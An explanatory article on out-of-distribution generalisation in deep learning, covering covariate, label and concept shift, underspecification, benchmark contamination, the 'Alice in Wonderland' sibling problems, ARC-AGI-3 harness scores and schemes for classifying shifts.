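# Out-of-distribution generalisation failures in deep learning and how they are classified

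## Training data, test data and what happens when they differ

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct answers on inputs that differ systematically from its training data. A deep-learning model is a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match a body of examples. Such a model can do very well on new examples from the same source and badly on examples from another. The failures fall roughly into four kinds: failure to combine known skills, failure under a change of domain, reliance on spurious features, and brittleness to inputs chosen because they cause errors. Telling these apart requires some elementary statistics and a rough idea of how developers train language models.

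### Fitting a model and testing it

Take a program that labels product reviews as positive or negative. Its developer collects n reviews, x₁ to xₙ, with their correct labels, y₁ to yₙ, and chooses a loss function ℓ, which measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, though developers usually train with smoother ones. If f is the function that the network computes, its average loss on the examples is

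(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and training consists largely in changing the parameters, a little at a time, to make it smaller. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents this as a practical strategy. The developer minimises the empirical risk in the hope of also making the risk small, that is, the expected loss over the whole population from which the examples come. Write P for the probability distribution of that population, the training distribution. Then

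R(f, P) = the expected value of ℓ(f(X), Y) when the pair (X, Y) comes from P.

A large network can memorise its training examples, so a low empirical risk alone is weak evidence that R(f, P) is low. Developers therefore hold out a random subset of the examples, train on the rest, and test on the held-out ones. Memorising the training examples does not help on this test, and the held-out examples also come from P, so the average loss on them estimates R(f, P). With 10,000 held-out reviews and a true error rate of 5%, the measured rate will usually be within half a percentage point of that.

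But the guarantee covers P and nothing else. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as a contract about performance on future data from the training distribution. Suppose now that users bring reviews from another website, with distribution Q. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, writes the risk there as

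R(f, Q) = R(f, P) + Δ,

where Δ is the price of the change from P to Q. Doubling the held-out set gives a better estimate of R(f, P) and no information about Δ. Data from Q are out-of-distribution (OOD) for this model, and data from P are in-distribution. A test can be OOD without causing any failure: Δ may be close to zero, or even negative if Q happens to contain easier inputs.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

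The size of Δ depends on what has changed. The table shows the three standard cases, where P(Y given X) is the probability of each answer for a given input, and P(X given Y) is the probability of each input for a given answer.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of inputs | P(Y given X), the correct answer to each input | A classifier that learned from film reviews receives mostly reviews of kitchen appliances |
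| Label shift | P(Y), how common each answer is | P(X given Y), what the inputs with a given answer look like | Spam grows from a tenth of all mail to half, while spam and honest mail each read as before |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X), the correct answer itself | Nothing need stay the same | "Who is the prime minister?" has a new correct answer after an election |

Label shift typically matters where the label causes the input, as *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) points out. An illness, for example, causes a patient's description of the symptoms. In an epidemic more patients have the illness, but they describe it in the same words. The terminology varies between papers. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for a change in the relation between input and answer, and *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) notes that "concept shift"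 sometimes means any distribution shift. The names matter less than Zhao's warning that a diagnosis of covariate shift is useful only if the correct answers have stayed the same, which people often fail to check.

Covariate shift can do a good deal of damage while the model stays exactly as it was. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of type A inputs, which might be reviews in plain English, and on 30% of type B inputs, which might be reviews full of sarcasm. In the training source 95% of reviews are of type A and 5% of type B. The error rate is then

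0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 1.9% + 1.5% = 3.4%.

On another website the mix is 40% type A and 60% type B, and the same classifier has an error rate of

0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 30% = 0.8% + 18% = 18.8%.

So Δ is 15.4 percentage points, although the model's parameters and the reviews' correct labels have not changed. The model was already weak on type B reviews, but a held-out set of 1,000 reviews would contain only about 50 of them, and the 15 errors among those would be easy to overlook.

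Anyone who had counted errors separately for each type could have predicted the 18.8%. The general method is to weight each held-out example by the ratio Q(x)/P(x), which here is 0.60/0.05 = 12 for type B and 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, for type A. The weighted average loss then estimates R(f, Q). But Zhao remarks that estimating the ratio for high-dimensional inputs is itself an OOD problem. The method also fails where P(x) is zero.

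Reweighting does not help against concept shift, because the old answers are now wrong, and more training data can increase the error. *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* derives the error of a linear regression whose true coefficients change between training and test. The error falls steadily as the training set grows if the coefficients stay the same, but it can rise steadily if they change enough, because the extra examples fit the model more closely to a rule that no longer holds.

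### How developers train language models

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It produces text by choosing one token after another. In pretraining, developers minimise the average loss of these predictions over a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example answers, which the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a procedure scores them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a numerical result is correct.

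A language model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by RL, to write a long chain of thought.

Each stage of training has its own data, so a language model has several training distributions. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of tests on language models, therefore classifies a shift by the two data sets it lies between (pretraining, fine-tuning or test). A question about maritime law may be unlike any of the SFT examples but similar to much of the pretraining text. In RL, the distribution also changes during training. Developers often score answers with a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences and is trained on people's comparisons of answers from an earlier stage. As Zhao explains, strong optimisation can lead the language model to answers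 unlike any that people compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate. With web-scale pretraining, it is also hard to state what P contains.

### Rare inputs and inputs outside the support

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. Zhao proves that if some region of inputs lies outside the support of P but has positive probability under Q, no learner with data from P alone can guarantee good answers there. Two yes-or-no tasks can have the same correct answers everywhere except in this region, where the answers are reversed. Their training data are identical, however many examples the developer collects, so the learner must return the same model for both. Each answer the model gives in the region is wrong in exactly one of the two tasks, so its two error rates there add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

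The proof rules out a guarantee of correct answers outside the support, but a model may still answer correctly there if its training happens to favour the right kind of function. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the existing definition of concept shift fails when the training and test supports do not match, because P(Y given X) is undefined under the training distribution for inputs outside its support.

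Rare inputs still have positive probability under P, so enough data from P will include them, and errors on them count towards the risk in proportion to their frequency. If one input in a million belongs to some type, failing on every input of that type raises the error rate by only 0.0001 percentage points, which a held-out test of ordinary size will not detect. In the worked example, type B made up only 5% of the training source but was inside its support, which is why reweighting could predict the result.

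Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, in which some number of a's is followed by equally many b's, as in aabb. A prompt such as abaa has probability zero under this grammar because it has a's after a b, so the loss does not constrain how the model continues it. The continuation can still follow the grammar's other rule by making the two letters equally frequent. The model did this for 43.7% of such prompts, on average over 20 training runs, while an untrained model never did. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models with an additional loss term, one on helpful data and the other on poisoned data. All three trained models reached the same minimal test loss, but their success on the zero-probability prompts differed widely.

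Prompts that are merely rare need a separate argument. If every string has some probability, a perfect fit to unlimited data would determine the model's behaviour on every prompt, but real models only come close to a perfect fit. Reizinger and colleagues prove that, for long enough prompts, a model can be arbitrarily close to the training distribution by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (which the test loss reflects), and still lack the distribution's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

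The support of P can include inputs that are absent from the training sample. Most long sentences, for example, are absent from any sample, but many of them are possible under P. A test point drawn from P can also be geometrically novel, for example by lying outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without hollows or gaps that contains every training point. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) recounts the argument that most test points lie outside this hull when inputs have many dimensions.

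*Beyond the Training Distribution* provides evidence that errors can become serious even away from the edge of the training distribution's support. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) enumerated about 7 million short arithmetic programs and trained small transformers to write a program from 1,000 input-output pairs. In one experiment, the training and test sets were drawn from the same set of programs and differed only in sampling frequencies. A model trained on a sample spread evenly over program behaviour solved 30.5% of the test problems at the first attempt when the test set had the same spread, but about 10% on two test sets with other spreads. Unequal difficulty does not obviously explain the gap, since a model trained on a more varied sample scored about 19% on all three test sets.

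In the other experiment, Voigt and colleagues trained models on a central region of the programs and tested them outside it. Where the outer region contained unfamiliar syntax, the score fell from 18.8% to 13.0%. Where it contained unfamiliar behaviour, the score stayed at 13.1%. Changing frequencies within the support therefore lowered the score more than leaving the support did. These were small networks of two to eight layers that wrote no chain of thought, and the result may not carry over to large models. But it shows that a model is not always badly wrong on inputs outside the support.

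### Underspecification

A model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on which function training happens to select, usually from many possible ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same held-out risk.

The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is a standard epidemic model with no neural network. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and remain infectious for D days on average. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population has the disease at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues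 show two fits to the same early data whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude. The fitting procedure returned one or the other depending on its starting value of D.

Training data leaves far more of a neural network's behaviour undetermined. The same team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the initial parameters. On standard test images, the copies had a mean accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, their mean accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

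The best-known case from text is in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out data. They then tested the models on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, and guessing would give 50%. The models were fairly consistent in most other categories of this test, so the variation was concentrated on a point that the training data had left undecided. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the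 better and the worse models occupy separate basins of the loss landscape, the surface that gives the loss for each setting of the parameters. They therefore seem to be distinct solutions rather than noisy copies of one.

Models with the same held-out score can also disagree on inputs from the training distribution. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two fine-tuning runs that both scored 60% but made the same prediction on only 20% of the examples, the minimum possible with those scores.

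D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure. In a structural failure, a spurious feature improves predictions on the training distribution P, so every model with the lowest risk on P uses it, and retraining with a new seed reproduces the same fault. With underspecification, the retrained models differ from one another, so a developer can in principle choose among them. Both can contribute to a single error, but they call for different remedies.

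The loss then cannot decide between the candidates, so the choice depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training procedure to arrive at some functions rather than others. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) compared five architectures on six artificial languages. In one language, every string starts with b and contains an even number of a's. An LSTM, a Mamba model and a transformer reached test losses between 0.274 and 0.277 on this language. Given prompts that start with a, which the language does not allow, they kept the number of a's even in 86%, 59% and 45% of cases respectively. Some of this gap was already present on ordinary prompts, so not all of it comes from differences in extrapolation. The transformer did best on the more complex languages, and no architecture did best on all six.

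*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure of how much the training data leaves undetermined outside its support. The measure is the largest disagreement, within a distance δ of the training support, between any two models in a class that agree perfectly on the support. This disagreement grows with δ, and narrowing the class of models can reduce it but not increase it.

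More varied training data can also lead a model to learn a general rule instead of memorising specific cases. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports an experiment in which particular tokens always played particular roles during training, then swapped roles in the test. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed on the swapped roles, whereas models with a larger vocabulary succeeded. Presumably, memorising each token's role can substitute for learning the rule only when the vocabulary is small.

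The cost of retraining large language models makes it hard to measure the size of this effect in them. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes, and found outliers among them, but their largest model has only 410 million parameters. D'Amour and colleagues examined one image classifier with much broader pretraining than ResNet-50. Its accuracy on standard images was higher, at 86.2%, but across 30 fine-tuning runs, its scores on photographs of the same kinds of objects in unusual settings still varied five times as much as its scores on the standard test.

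## Whether a test is new to a model trained on the web

The developers of most leading language models do not disclose their training data, which are too vast for anyone to read. Papers still often describe a test as out-of-distribution, sometimes only because its questions look unusual to the people who wrote them. If the training data contain many similar questions, a high score on the test is poor evidence of generalisation.

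### Three meanings of "new"

Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer to this riddle is seven, because Alice is his sister too. The riddle is a new item for a model if its exact text is absent from the training data. It belongs to a new type if riddles about counting siblings are rare there. It needs a new method if no training example, on any subject, shows how to solve it, which here means counting a person not listed among the sisters.

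New items are easy to make. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers, and even a training set of 10¹⁴ tokens could contain only a tiny fraction of them. The product of two random 20-digit numbers is therefore almost certainly a new item, even though multiplication is a common type of problem and any arithmetic textbook explains the method. Claims about generalisation mostly concern new types or new methods, but the usual checks look only for copies of the items.

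### Searching the training data

A test is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training data. Developers usually look for contamination by matching strings, for example by checking whether a test item and a training text share 13 words in a row. Such filters miss reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model enough to solve it.

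The researchers used Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. They turned the test items and about 260 GB of training text into vectors, so that texts with similar content lay close together. They then used another language model to judge whether the closest pairs posed the same problem. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate in this text, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-competition site. The researchers reproduced several developers' filters, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected this error.

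To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, although the fine-tuning data contained no duplicates of the second half. Fine-tuning on texts that were merely similar in content barely changed the score. When only 4 in 10,000 training examples were duplicates, which is the researchers' estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on held-out MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points. The effect was smaller on MBPP, where semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 7 points.

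Contamination can therefore raise a model's score on items that are not in its training data, because the model has become familiar with that type of item. The gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks, though the comparison for MuSR is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the benchmark related to MuSR, where guessing gives about 24%, so those problems may have been too hard for it to show any gain.

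Searching the pretraining data can show that a test is not new, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that it is new. Spiesberger and colleagues found nothing resembling the MuSR problems, but they examined only a random 1% of the pretraining data. A text that occurs 100 times in the full data has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being missing from such a sample. Searching for a method is harder than searching for a text, because the same step can occur in texts on different subjects. Outsiders cannot search the data if it is undisclosed.

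### Constructing a test that should be new

Researchers can instead write test items after a model's training cutoff, the date its developers stopped collecting data. The exact items are then absent from the training data, provided that the developers report the cutoff correctly and do not fine-tune the model on later material. But a new programming exercise may still have hundreds of semantic duplicates on the web, and it stays new only until developers collect data for the next model.

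Another approach is to vary known items, as GSM-Symbolic does by changing the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. If the variant is no harder, a model that solves the original but fails the variant has probably memorised the original or relied on some irrelevant detail. Success on the variant shows only that the model can handle new items of that type. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) used programs to generate easy problems, such as counting tasks, and found that the leading models of mid-2025 often failed on them. Researchers can generate as many new items as they want with such a program, but once it is public, developers can use it to generate just as much training data.

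Researchers can also invent artificial tasks or use systems that little has been written about. EsoLang-Bench uses obscure programming languages, and another benchmark uses Boolean circuits. Such tasks are more likely to be new to the model, at least until other people publish examples of them. But designers usually build them from familiar concepts, so the method for solving a task may be familiar even if the task looks new. The model may also fail because the input format is awkward rather than because the task is new.

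The surest method is to train a small model from scratch on data that the researchers control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which notes how hard it is to define truly OOD data for large language models, uses a model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of short stories by GPT-4. The researchers then add typos to the test stories. GPT-4's stories should contain almost no typos, so the typos are new to the model, and the researchers can set the size of the shift by choosing how many words to misspell. The model reads single characters, so a typo cannot change how a word splits into tokens.

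With numerical data, one can even calculate how much of a test lies outside the training domain. *Positional Attention* (2024) does this for lists of numbers whose test values cover a wider range than the training values. For lists of two numbers and a scale factor of two, a test list lies inside the training domain with probability at most 43.75%. Of 1,000 test lists, at least 562 or 563 should therefore lie outside on average, and the probability that fewer than 500 do is at most

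exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.0625²) ≈ 0.0004.

For lists of eight numbers and a scale factor of ten, the probability that a test list lies inside the region covered by the training data is at most 0.34%. No comparable calculation is possible for a model trained on the web. However, a small model's failure on typos or large numbers may be weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger.

### The "Alice in Wonderland" problems

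In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested generalisation without first proving that the test was new. They wrote a template in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to state how many sisters Alice's brother has. The correct answer is always M + 1. Changing N and M within the range of ordinary families doesn't change the problem's structure or difficulty, so a model that has learned the method should do about equally well on every version.

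The researchers tested each model on each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Chance cannot explain this difference, because GPT-4 had 60 trials per version, which makes the standard error of each success rate at most 6.5 percentage points. The pattern persisted when the prompt encouraged the model to think carefully before answering. Averaged over four versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other conventional language models stayed below 40%, and some never gave a correct answer.

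To check whether the models lacked a basic skill, such as adding small numbers or understanding family relations, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of Alice's family and changed only the question. They asked for the number of brothers Alice's sister has, the number of siblings Alice has, or the total number of girls, which is M + 1, the same answer as in the original problem. Models that had almost always failed on the original did well on all three questions, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The researchers had also matched the correct answers across the original and control problems, so a preference for certain numbers is unlikely to explain the failures.

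*Alice in Wonderland* (2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the wording of the four versions. They differ in one other way: two mention the brothers first and two mention the sisters first. Order alone does not seem to account for the results. When the researchers added the sentence "Alice is female", GPT-4o was nearly always right on one version with each order and did much worse on the other two. The sentence also raised average scores, although the pronoun "she" already gave the same information.

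Reasoning models did better on average, but their scores still fluctuated. Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on less exposed problems, including AIW Friends, which replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. The table compares some of their results with scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and MATH-500, a set of advanced school problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
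|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The last model solved nearly three-quarters of the competition problems and almost none of the much simpler ones about friends. The fluctuations affected both models trained by SFT alone and models also trained with RL. Two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, fluctuated only weakly and averaged above 70% across three kinds of problem. Nezhurina and colleagues note that contamination could explain this, since OpenAI does not disclose the training data. The same caveat applies to any closed model's success, so the method is much better at finding a deficit than at showing that a model has none.

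Nezhurina and colleagues argue that scores on standard benchmarks are high partly because test questions have leaked into training data. Their main example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, a month after the original Alice problem became public. It was right nearly every time on the original and on a version with Bob in place of Alice. It did much worse on a version with both Alice and Bob, which the researchers had not yet published when the model came out. They then reproduced this pattern by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples from the original template. Its success rate rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original problem, but it still did poorly on the version with both Alice and Bob.

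The fine-tuning experiment shows that leakage can produce such a pattern, much as in the MuSR experiment, where the gains stayed within the benchmark. Whether leakage produced Claude's pattern remains uncertain, because one month is a short time for a new problem to enter a model's training data, and older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also scored differently on the two versions. The gap between benchmark and Alice scores might also arise because a model is good at competition mathematics but unusually weak at this sort of riddle. The fluctuations are stronger evidence because they do not depend on any assumption about leakage. However, the researchers acknowledge that the fluctuations come from a small family of similar problems, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

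### ARC-AGI-3 and the date of a test

A test that is new to one model may be familiar to its successor. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score depends on how many actions the player needs on each level compared with people new to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve all the games and describes tests with about 500 members of the public.

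At the release, the best frontier model scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish. That score reflects a rescoring in April; Zeng and colleagues give 0.51%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

The semi-private games may still have been new to Astra, but people had been studying public games of the same type for months. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% on the public games from April, for a harness into which ARC Prize had built as much human intelligence as it could. Zeng and colleagues later reported 99% with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program. ARC Prize had not verified that result. Outsiders cannot tell whether Astra's training data included material about the public games.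 The rise from 0.50% may reflect a better ability to learn unfamiliar games, greater familiarity with this type of game, or both.

On the same day, ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for Astra on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. This score shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's memory system. On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and every developer's model works under the same conditions, so the Standard score is suitable for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

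The games were equally new in both harnesses, but with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. Much of its shortfall on the Standard harness therefore came from the handling of memory, not from an inability to work out unfamiliar rules. The same was probably true of some earlier models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6. Zhao's definition of a language-model benchmark includes the formats and scoring rules as well as the prompts, so under that definition the two harnesses are different test distributions.

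In October 2026, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* still gave Astra's results as 62.7% and 99.9%. Even the higher result covers only a narrow kind of novelty. ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### Whether such a model has an "outside"

One could argue that "out-of-distribution" (OOD) no longer means anything for a model trained on nearly everything, because nothing lies outside its training distribution. *OODBench* (2026) makes a version of this argument about models that process both images and text. Researchers used to create OOD tests by leaving some categories of object out of the training set and testing on those. Data from the open web has no complete list of categories, so nobody can verify that a category is absent.

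This objection is sound against claims of novelty made without evidence, but it does not show that every test is familiar. If any text could appear on the web, the support of the training distribution includes every possible text. A text with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ is then inside the support, but it is expected to occur only 10⁻¹⁶ times in 10¹⁴ draws, so the training data will almost certainly not contain it. A test can also be out-of-distribution (OOD) while remaining inside the support.

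Artificial tasks illustrate the reply. A researcher can shuffle the alphabet at random after a model's training has ended and ask the model to encode a sentence with the resulting cipher. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ such ciphers, so the model has almost certainly never seen this one. But substitution ciphers and explanations of how to apply them are common on the web, so the cipher is a new item that needs no new method. A game with hidden rules is a better candidate for a new type, at least when it first appears. But its designer has to make it solvable by people without special training, so it must rely on ideas that most people already have, and people have written about most of those ideas on the web. For a large model, the objection is therefore strongest against claims that a task needs a new method.

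## The schemes used to classify the failures

A low score does not show why a model failed, even when the test is clearly new to it. Researchers have proposed several schemes for classifying these failures. The schemes differ partly because some classify pairs of data sets, others experiments, and others the behaviour of a model. A good scheme should help people predict failures on untried inputs and find a remedy.

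### A medical question in an unfamiliar style

Suppose a patient tells a language model that she has "well, sort of a tight feeling, maybe" in her chest when she climbs stairs, and the model tells her to rest at home. When a doctor describes the same symptoms in plain clinical prose, the model correctly recommends an examination. Suppose also that the hedges are only her way of speaking, so the model should have recommended an examination to her too.

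Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this invented example in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. They had a small language model rewrite 100 patient cases in two styles, one full of hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe", the other full of exclamations and words like "really". Four language models and 36 medical students then answered three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed further resources such as a laboratory test. The researchers measured the stability of the answers by mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original case reveals about the answer to the rewritten one. Mutual information was significantly higher for the students, and the researchers concluded that changes in style and gender markers affect the models more.

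However, mutual information can be low even when a model's answers are stable. A model that answers "no" to every case has a mutual information of zero, because when answers never vary, one answer gives no information about another. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended further resources, so some of the gap may come from uniform answers rather than unstable ones. The students agreed only moderately with one another, so many cases had no clear correct answer. A hedge can also change the clinical content, since a patient who is unsure whether she has chest pain has reported less than one who is sure. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, were already old when the study came out.

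It is also unclear how unfamiliar a hedged style is to the model. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) credits pretraining on forums, question-and-answer sites and colloquial health articles with enabling language models to translate everyday language into medical terms. If the developer in the chest-pain example fine-tuned the model on examination questions in clinical prose, the patient's style is new relative to the fine-tuning data, whatever the pretraining data contain.

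### Comparing the training and test data

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, classify the difference between two data sets without reference to any particular model. They assume that a fixed rule assigns the correct answer y and that certain features of the input determine it. In the example these are the symptoms. The remaining features, such as style, do not determine the answer but may still vary with it. Write z for a value of these remaining features, and p and q for probabilities in the training and test data. Let S be the set of values that occur in only one of the two data sets, and T the set of values that occur in both. Diversity shift and correlation shift are then

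D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y given z) − q(y given z)| dz.

Diversity shift measures how much of the data has features missing from the other data set. Correlation shift measures how far the link between shared features and answers has changed. The square root in its formula gives little weight to features that are rare in either data set. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

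Take a single feature with two values, hedged and plain. If no training message is hedged but 30% of the test messages are, then only "hedged" belongs to S, and

D_div = ½ × |0 − 0.3| = 0.15.

Now suppose instead that half the messages in both data sets are hedged. In the training data, 80% of the hedged messages and 20% of the plain ones describe harmless complaints, while in the test data the figure is 50% for both. For each style, the probabilities of "harmless" and "urgent" both change by 0.3, which gives

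D_cor = ½ × [0.5 × (0.3 + 0.3) + 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.3)] = 0.3.

The chest-pain example could therefore be either kind of shift. It is diversity shift if the fine-tuning data contained no hedged messages, and correlation shift if the data contained many but mostly from patients with nothing seriously wrong. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which still uses the scheme, describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift and traces correlation shift to a hidden variable that influences both the features and the answer. In this example, the hidden variable might be the website the messages came from, if one site attracts anxious people with minor complaints.

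Nobody can list all the features of an image in advance, so Ye and colleagues estimated the two shifts by training a network to tell which data set a labelled example came from. The network can succeed only by using features whose frequency or link to the label differs between the data sets. They tested the method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The correlation between colour and digit was 0.1 in the training data. When they raised it from 0.1 to 0.9 in the test data, the estimated correlation shift rose from 0.00 to 0.67, and the estimated diversity shift stayed at 0.00. When they left the correlation unchanged and added blue to the test digits, the estimates were 0.93 for diversity shift and 0.00 for correlation shift.

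To test whether the distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift points to a remedy, Ye and colleagues compared plain training with 15 algorithms intended for OOD data. None consistently beat plain training under both kinds of shift. Three algorithms did better than plain training on data sets with mainly diversity shift and worse on those with mainly correlation shift, and two did the reverse. This suggests that the right remedy depends on the kind of shift, but the evidence is weak, because the two algorithms that did better under correlation shift beat plain training only on Colored MNIST, an artificial data set, and matched it on the two more realistic ones. Ye and colleagues also warn that the size of a shift indicates only which algorithms are more likely to do well, not how difficult the shift is.

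Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, provide stronger evidence that classifying a shift can help in choosing a remedy. They distinguish covariate shift, label shift and spurious correlation, and give each a degree between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no shift. For spurious correlation, the degree is the share of training examples in which the feature and the label agree. It would be 0.8 for the messages above, because 80% are either hedged and harmless or plain and urgent. They resampled annotated data to build many training sets with known degrees of each shift, and trained models on them with five algorithms. They then trained a separate network to take a training set's degrees of shift and a few other properties and predict which algorithms would suit it. On new combinations of shifts and on new data sets, including two of text, the algorithms this network chose led to significantly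 lower error than using any single algorithm throughout.

Knowing the kind and degree of shift therefore helps in choosing a remedy, at least for classifiers. The method mainly requires training data in which someone has labelled the suspect feature, and such data is rarely available for a model pretrained at web scale. The selector may also fail on shifts unlike those in its own training data.

Neither scheme covers all four kinds of failure. Ye and colleagues assume that every value of the features that determine the answer occurs in both data sets. If a combination of these features counts as a value, a new combination breaks the assumption, so the scheme does not cover compositional failures. An adversarial input might show up as a diversity or a correlation shift, but the two quantities do not indicate whether someone searched for that input.

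### Classifying experiments and papers

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* presents a scheme for experiments, GenBench, with five axes:

- the researchers' motivation, which may be practical, cognitive (a comparison with people), intrinsic (whether the model has learned the intended task) or a concern for fairness
- the type of generalisation, which may be compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, or robustness
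- the statistical type of the shift
- the source of the shift, which may be natural data, an artificial split of natural data, a mixture of natural and generated data, or generated data alone
- the stages of training and testing between which the shift lies.

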